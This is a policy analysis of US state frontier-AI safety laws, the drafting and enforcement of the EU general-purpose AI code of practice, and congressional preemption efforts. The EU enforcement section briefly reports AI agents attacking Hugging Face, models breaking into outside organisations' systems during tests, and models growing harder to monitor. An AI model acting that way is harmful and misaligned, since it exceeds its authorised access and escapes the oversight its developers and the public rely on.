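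SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections are fairly strong, although they cover fewer people than SB 1047 would have.

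The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has reporting duties but can't be fined under that clause for ignoring them.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well California enforces SB 53. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, but incident reports, whistleblower reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Those summaries should give legislators their first regular evidence of whether companies are reporting anything.

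### What SB 1047 had that SB 53 lacks

The most significant provision SB 53 dropped is the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company may release a model it has judged dangerous, as long as it follows its framework and publishes a summary of the assessment. SB 53 also drops the shutdown duty, and it requires companies to describe their security without setting a standard for it.

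SB 53 also dropped the independent audits, the customer checks for large computing clusters, the board that would have approved state guidance, and the provision letting a state agency reset the compute threshold. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, which must pass another bill to adopt them.

SB 53's maximum penalty is at most a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a first violation, but it is easier to impose because the attorney general can seek it without showing harm or an imminent threat. A company that skips the tests it promised therefore risks a fine even if nobody is hurt.

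### New York's RAISE Act in three versions

New York's law began as a stricter bill but ended up similar to California's. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later became a target of the industry's election spending, sponsored the RAISE Act. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. It would have required yearly independent audits, protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers, and banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached 5 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a developer's frontier models, and 15 per cent for repeat violations.

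New York legislators weakened the RAISE Act before passing it in June 2025. The version that passed, the Senate's third, no longer included the audits or whistleblower protections. It also capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, instead of at a percentage of the developer's computing costs. This lowered the maximum for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing.

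But the ban survived. The bill defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The attorney general could have sought an injunction as well as a fine, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which could include stolen model weights or a critical failure of controls if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

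Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025. The AGORA database's entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* summarises the enacted version as still prohibiting deployments that pose critical harm risks. But the law was already due to change. New York governors can agree amendments with legislative leaders and sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass them the following year. Hochul's approval memo raised concerns and made her signature conditional on such an agreement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo's last line: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

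The legislature finished passing the amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment appears to have removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The text published by the New York State Senate repealed the whole article that the 2025 act had created, including the ban, and put a new article in its place. Cooley describes the result as closely tracking SB 53, which has no ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures as the key provisions.

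Maximum fines fell by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. If a company could save $5 million by skipping a safety measure, a maximum fine of $10 million could make compliance cheaper, provided the company thought enforcement more likely than not. With a maximum of $1 million, a single fine would be less than the savings even if enforcement were certain. The law would then have to rely on repeated fines or the company's fear of bad publicity.

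The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and replaced the original spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* also reports a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text Hochul signed in December would have taken effect after 90 days, but enforcement now starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York therefore never had a practical chance to enforce the stricter version.

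New York did keep some advantages over California. Gounardes's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, emphasises the shorter reporting deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can issue rules and is funded by fees on developers. It may matter more in the long run than the fines, because its own staff and income give someone in the state government a continuing reason to check compliance.

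Hochul required the amendment, but it is less clear who persuaded her. Gounardes's announcement describes "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" to the bill, but he was its sponsor. Once both houses had passed it, the governor could still veto it, so anyone who wanted a weaker law had good reason to focus on her. She may also have wanted New York's rules to match California's so that companies would not have to comply with two different sets.

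### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier safety law. Its House of Representatives unanimously approved SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely modelled on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with published safety practices, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

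Illinois's law also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. California and New York legislators both dropped the same idea in 2025, and Illinois's audits will start two years earlier than those in the abandoned California draft would have. An auditor could catch a company that had skipped the tests it promised, which a regulator reading published summaries might easily miss. However, a compliance audit does not establish whether a model is safe to release.

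Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the whistleblower and state disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later. Opponents have almost 18 months from the signing to get the audit requirement repealed or preempted before the first audit is due.

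Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. If so, a company operating nationally will have to pay for Illinois's audits wherever it is based.

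### California's voluntary route

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, said it put into law one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, according to his office. But the framework is voluntary for the companies whose models would be assessed. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law has the Government Operations Agency run the framework instead.

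AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed a version whose minimum standards applied to audits carried out under any state statute. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the registry alone will not make frontier developers hire auditors.

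These laws may still help solve the shortage of auditors that led California's legislators to put off audits until 2030. Illinois will create demand for auditors in 2028, and California is setting up a system to approve them. If California later decides to require audits, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them. But OpenAI's support for SB 813 is little evidence of whether it would accept a compulsory version, since it opposed SB 1047.

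### The state laws compared

The table below has two columns for the RAISE Act because the legislature replaced the text it passed in June 2025, which Hochul signed that December. The 72-hour deadline for Illinois comes from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which marked it as unconfirmed before the governor signed the bill.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE as signed, 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 | Illinois SB 315, signed 2026 |
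|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing per model | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Over $500 million revenue |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently removed | Not among its main duties |
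| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Reportedly 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who manage safety risks | No | No | Employees |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
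| Start | Never | January 2026 | Due March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

Judging by the table, sponsors may have kept their bills alive by weakening them. Newsom vetoed the bill with audits and a release ban, then signed one with neither. Hochul signed a release ban only after legislators had agreed to rewrite the act. The concessions seem to have won over governors more than the industry, since trade groups still opposed SB 53 after the September cuts. The weakened rules also required little change from the largest developers, because the leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in SB 53.

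However, a signed law may still not last. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, and Congress could preempt a light state law as easily as a strict one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for challenges under Trump's executive order. The sponsors' concessions will not necessarily protect the laws from such challenges.

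The more hopeful reading is that a modest first law made stricter ones possible. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Illinois used it as one and added audits. But Illinois legislators might have wanted audits even without California's law, since AI had advanced a good deal by 2026. New York fits this reading less well. Its legislature passed a release ban and much larger fines before Newsom signed SB 53, and the amendment then brought most of the act down to California's level. So even without federal preemption, a modest law can limit how strict other states' laws are, as well as give them a starting point.

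The concessions explain more of the table. Since 2025 the states have added ways to check what companies do, including Illinois's audits, New York's new office and California's registry of auditors. They have not brought back a clear ban on releasing dangerous models, or fines large enough to worry a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The case for starting small would be much stronger if Illinois's audits began on schedule in 2028 and another state or Congress then adopted them.

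## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: what changed between drafts

The EU argued over the details of its AI law after passing it, whereas American state legislators mostly settled how strict their laws would be before those laws took effect. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets out the duties for the most capable models in only a few paragraphs and leaves most of the practical detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, while developers, campaigners, members of the European Parliament and the US government tried to influence the text.

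### What the Act requires

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. In practice, the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the term to models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

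The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and it applies regardless of the provider's revenue. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not specify which tests to run, how strong the security must be or when a risk is too high to accept.

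The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

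### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and required them to have no financial interests in the industry. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance.

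About 1,000 people and organisations took part or asked to. The chairs published drafts for comment in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, but the chairs delivered it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

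The third draft contained two commitments for every provider of a general-purpose model and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. It also dropped the key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office fixed measures for checking whether companies kept their commitments. The chairs said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. This moved the code towards having companies describe what they do, much as SB 53 does in California.

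### What a company gains by signing

A company that signs the code gets a ready-made way to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called this a "clear, collaborative route to compliance", ASIS International reported. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and the third draft stated that following the code was not conclusive evidence of it.

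A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way to prove that it meets them. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, say it must show that its methods are as effective as the code's, which takes a lot of work. The Commission has also told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

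Weakening the code does not repeal the statute behind it, and Oliver and colleagues included a clause to this effect. A provider still has to assess and reduce systemic risks even if the code omits a measure. But the AI Office has limited staff and will naturally check signatories against the text they signed, so a duty missing from the code is much less likely to be enforced.

Because signing was voluntary, companies also had leverage over the drafting. If the largest developers had refused to sign, the code would have looked like a failure. One civil society participant told campaigners that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and his co-author argued that the Commission was giving up more than it needed to, because it could adopt the code by a legal act that would give it general validity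 across the EU, whether or not the companies had signed.

### Four provisions from the first draft to the final text

The table follows four of the most disputed provisions.

| Provision | First two drafts | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list of systemic risks | On an optional list | Off the main list, but companies must consider discrimination when they look for other risks | Partly restored |
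| External evaluation | Independent expert assessment before release | Required before release unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with exceptions for models no riskier than existing safe ones and for failed searches for an evaluator | Kept, with a narrower scope |
| Copyright | "Copyright due diligence" on datasets from third parties | "Reasonable efforts" to get information about them | No measure on third-party datasets; firmer safeguards against infringing output | Weakened for training data, strengthened for output |
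| Public disclosure | Safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed | Relevant information, "where necessary" | Summaries, where necessary | Weakened |

#### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft divided risks into a main list, which signatories had to assess and reduce, and a list of additional risks for them to consider. Discrimination stayed on the main list in the second draft, but the third draft moved it to the optional list. Four risks remained on the main list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

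Under the third draft, a company had to look into an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression organisation, objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

The phrase about high-impact capabilities comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which gives the change some legal basis. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a powerful new one, so discrimination is arguably not specific to the most capable models. But the definition also includes effects on fundamental rights, and a model that many employers use could spread the same bias across a whole labour market.

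The final text kept the four main risks and required signatories to look for others. Each signatory must list the risks its model might pose, starting from broad categories that include fundamental rights, and then decide which are systemic. The code gives discrimination as an example, so a company must consider it but can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued when its enforcement powers began, lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

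#### External evaluation

Outside testing survived the drafting better than the other three provisions. The first draft asked for independent experts to test a model before release. The third draft required "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently safe. After release, companies also had to help outside researchers explore the model's risks.

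The final text requires companies to have outside evaluators test their models, which is narrower than a full assessment of the models' risks. A company is exempt if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could matter a great deal while there are few qualified evaluators.

Even with these exceptions, signatories have a duty that neither California nor New York kept in its law, and the compliance audits in Illinois's law may not involve testing a model.

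#### Copyright

The hardest fight was over copyright. A non-profit representative who followed the drafting said the industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the code's "make or break" chapter.

The first two drafts would have required developers to carry out copyright due diligence on training datasets assembled by others. Google and Microsoft objected that measures like this would reverse the burden of proof, making a company show that it had respected copyright instead of making the rights holder show that it hadn't. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained that authors can't prove anything if they don't know whether a company used their books.

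The third draft replaced due diligence on datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them, and the final text dropped the measure. The third draft had six copyright measures, while the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five in the final code. Companies must still respect instructions telling web crawlers not to collect a work, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers.

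The final code is stricter than the third draft about model output that infringes copyright. Under the draft, companies only had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of such output. The final code commits them to technical safeguards meant to prevent it and to terms that prohibit infringing uses. These safeguards will help an author whose pages a chatbot reproduces, but they won't help an author find out whether a developer trained on a pirated copy of their work.

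#### Public disclosure

Under the early drafts, developers would publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive passages removed. The third draft committed them to publishing relevant information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The final text kept that condition, called for summaries, and added exemptions for models no riskier than existing ones.

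The AI Office still receives the framework and a detailed report on each model. But the public gets less information than in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not publication is considered necessary. For the public to learn more in Europe, the AI Office would have to persuade companies that disclosure would reduce a systemic risk, or an employee would have to leak the documents.

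### The investigation into the lobbying

At the end of April 2025, before the chairs had finished the code, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into how technology companies had influenced it. The investigation draws on interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

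The groups first examined who had access to the chairs. Nearly 400 organisations were allowed to take part in the drafting, but only model developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half the reported invitation list. Other participants told the groups that they never saw the minutes, despite a promise to share them.

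Most organisations joined crowded online meetings instead. They submitted questions through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write to one another. Van der Geest said civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

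The most specific evidence is that Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk, and the next draft did so. The matching text makes it very likely that the companies coordinated, directly or through a trade association. It does not prove that their request caused the change, because the chairs had more than 300 other responses to the second draft, and the Act's definition of systemic risk gave them an independent reason to make it.

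The investigation also raised possible conflicts of interest among the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud. Accenture, which had several large developers as partners, had bought Intellera, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties did not automatically create a conflict but could be a political problem. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, so they may have had more influence on what the chairs read than on the drafting. In June 2025 the groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

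Both groups campaign against corporate influence in EU policy, and they chose which passages to quote from the leaked papers. They published before the final text came out, which partly reversed the changes on discrimination and copyright. Their evidence of corporate access is stronger than their evidence of its effect on the code, because nobody seriously disputes that the workshops took place.

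### How the companies, the Commission and the chairs replied

The companies argued that the drafts went beyond the Act. Google and Microsoft said so in their papers to governments, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened innovation. This was a serious legal objection. The code was meant to help companies comply with the Act, and they had a fair complaint if the AI Office used it to add duties that legislators had not approved.

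The argument was strongest on external evaluation. The Act requires model evaluation, but one of its recitals (introductory passages that explain a law's purpose) allows for either internal or independent testing, so the chairs had chosen the stricter option. The argument was weaker on copyright, because the Act already requires a policy for complying with EU law, and a company would struggle to be sure it complies if it knows nothing about the datasets it buys.

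Google also disputed the claim that it had privileged access. In a meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right that developers were outnumbered, but the separate workshops were more useful to a company than a seat among hundreds of people in an online meeting.

Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". But the chairs listed "provider workshops" among the main features of the process in their third draft, so not everyone had used the same channels. A better defence would have been that only the developers would have to carry out the measures, and that the chairs needed to ask them what was technically feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the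 think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

Oliver and colleagues said that their changes in the third draft mainly streamlined, simplified and clarified the text and added details. Their guiding principles included proportionality, meaning that a measure should not impose a burden "excessive in relation to the end sought". They also said they had followed the Act in deciding what belonged in the code. These reasons may well be sincere, but they are too general to explain why assessing the risk of discrimination became optional while assessing the risk of loss of control did not.

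### Pressure from Parliament and Washington

Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act thought the third draft misread it. *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Agence Europe, reports that they wrote to Virkkunen that assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe counts seven signatories, while Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former members. The signatories had no vote on the code, which needed approval only from the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states. But they could speak with some authority about what the legislators had intended, and the final text moved partway towards their position.

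The Trump administration, which was also hostile to state AI laws at home, opposed the code in a letter that the US Mission to the EU sent to the Commission in April 2025. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Bloomberg reported that the letter called the code too burdensome and pressed for a pause in applying the Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

The largest companies may have gained further access toward the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had shown the latest version only to a small group of leading US companies. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't document the claim. If the claim is right, the companies best placed to threaten not to sign could comment on the text when almost nobody else knew what it contained.

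### Who signed

When the final code came out in July 2025, the Commission turned down industry requests to delay enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sign a day after publication. Google and OpenAI later signed, as did Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

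Meta refused to sign the code. Its top lobbyist had said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes. In July its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the final code created legal uncertainty and still went far beyond the Act. The chairs had already made some changes the industry wanted, including making discrimination an optional risk in the third draft and dropping due diligence on datasets. These concessions may have helped to persuade other companies to sign.

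Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The company must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice fits the view that developers wanted to avoid the copyright rules more than safety testing.

### The Digital Omnibus delays one set of rules

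In November 2025, while the code was taking effect, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, moved to 2 August 2028.

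For some products the delay will last well beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when its requirements take effect must meet them only if its designer later changes it significantly. A company that sells recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this open-ended exemption.

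The Omnibus also tightened some rules. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The official reasons for delaying the high-risk rules help explain why this date did not change. The recitals of the delaying act cite late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Neither problem applied in the same way to general-purpose models, because the code of practice already served much of the purpose of a standard and the AI Office could enforce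 the rules without waiting for 27 governments.

Who had to comply may also have mattered. High-risk rules affect employers, banks, insurers and manufacturers in every member state, and many of them could ask their own governments for more time. The chairs of the code expected the rules on systemic risk to cover only a small number of companies, most of them American, so delaying those rules would have won European governments few votes. This is an inference, and the practical reasons might have been enough on their own.

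The Commission's November 2025 proposal left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged, although industry and the US government had both asked for a delay. Fear of rogue AI agents doesn't explain that decision. It came eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, though the attack made the decision look wise.

The new dates for high-risk systems are fixed. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the original proposal would have tied them to the readiness of standards, which standards bodies are slow to produce. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but legislators have already changed one, August 2026.

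### Enforcement from August to December 2026

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers, which it planned to continue. It can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, or have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these powers as tools for when discussion is not enough. A regulation on how the office will test models and run cases that may end in a fine entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

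The AI Office first used the powers later that month, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal discussions.

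Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic made the requests more urgent. Hugging Face had been attacked in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the Commission confirmed in October that it had asked both companies about them.

The incidents exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing, as the models involved were (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers say the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The lawyers' reading has reasonable support in the text, which exempts research and testing before a model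 goes on the market. But it would prevent the AI Office from acting on some of the most dangerous failures until a company had released the model.

The code doesn't fully solve this problem. Both companies signed it, and the third draft committed signatories to assessing and reducing risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development. But the AI Office can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover a test, a company's promise in the code to be careful during testing is hard to enforce.

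On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

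By early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines against a model developer. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, particularly when it may have to defend a new reading of the law in court. But companies deciding how much to spend on compliance have so far seen only information requests.

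Some of the code's supporters fear that the AI Office will be able to do nothing more than ask questions. In an open letter in November, three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

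## Congress and the preemption of state AI laws

The EU has a single AI law, but in the United States the states legislated first. Since May 2025, some members of Congress have been trying to override state laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, a discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act. The first attempt offered the states nothing in return, while the two most recent offered a federal safety law.

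### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text exempted generally applicable laws and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

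Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority instead of needing 60 votes to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and a ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to funding by adding $500 million to a federal broadband programme and requiring states that took a share to pause their AI laws for ten years. Democrats argued that the wording also put the programme's existing $42 billion at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the rule, accepted the ban once Cruz had limited it to the new money.

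Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, warned that both versions would curb state laws that set design, documentation or performance requirements for frontier AI, including the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed that June. A ten-year ban would also have blocked enforcement of the frontier laws that California and Illinois passed later.

On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which gave companies grounds to challenge almost any of the exempted laws in court. Blackburn withdrew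 her support the next day, saying states had to be able to protect their citizens until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the provision altogether. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

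### Why it lost so heavily

The margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. Once the compromise collapsed, voting to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing and given a senator's opponents an issue to use in the next campaign. A better measure is the number of Republicans needed to remove the provision, which was only four if all the Democrats voted together, because Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation also allows any senator to force a vote on an amendment, so party leaders could not protect the moratorium by bundling it with tax cuts that their members wanted.

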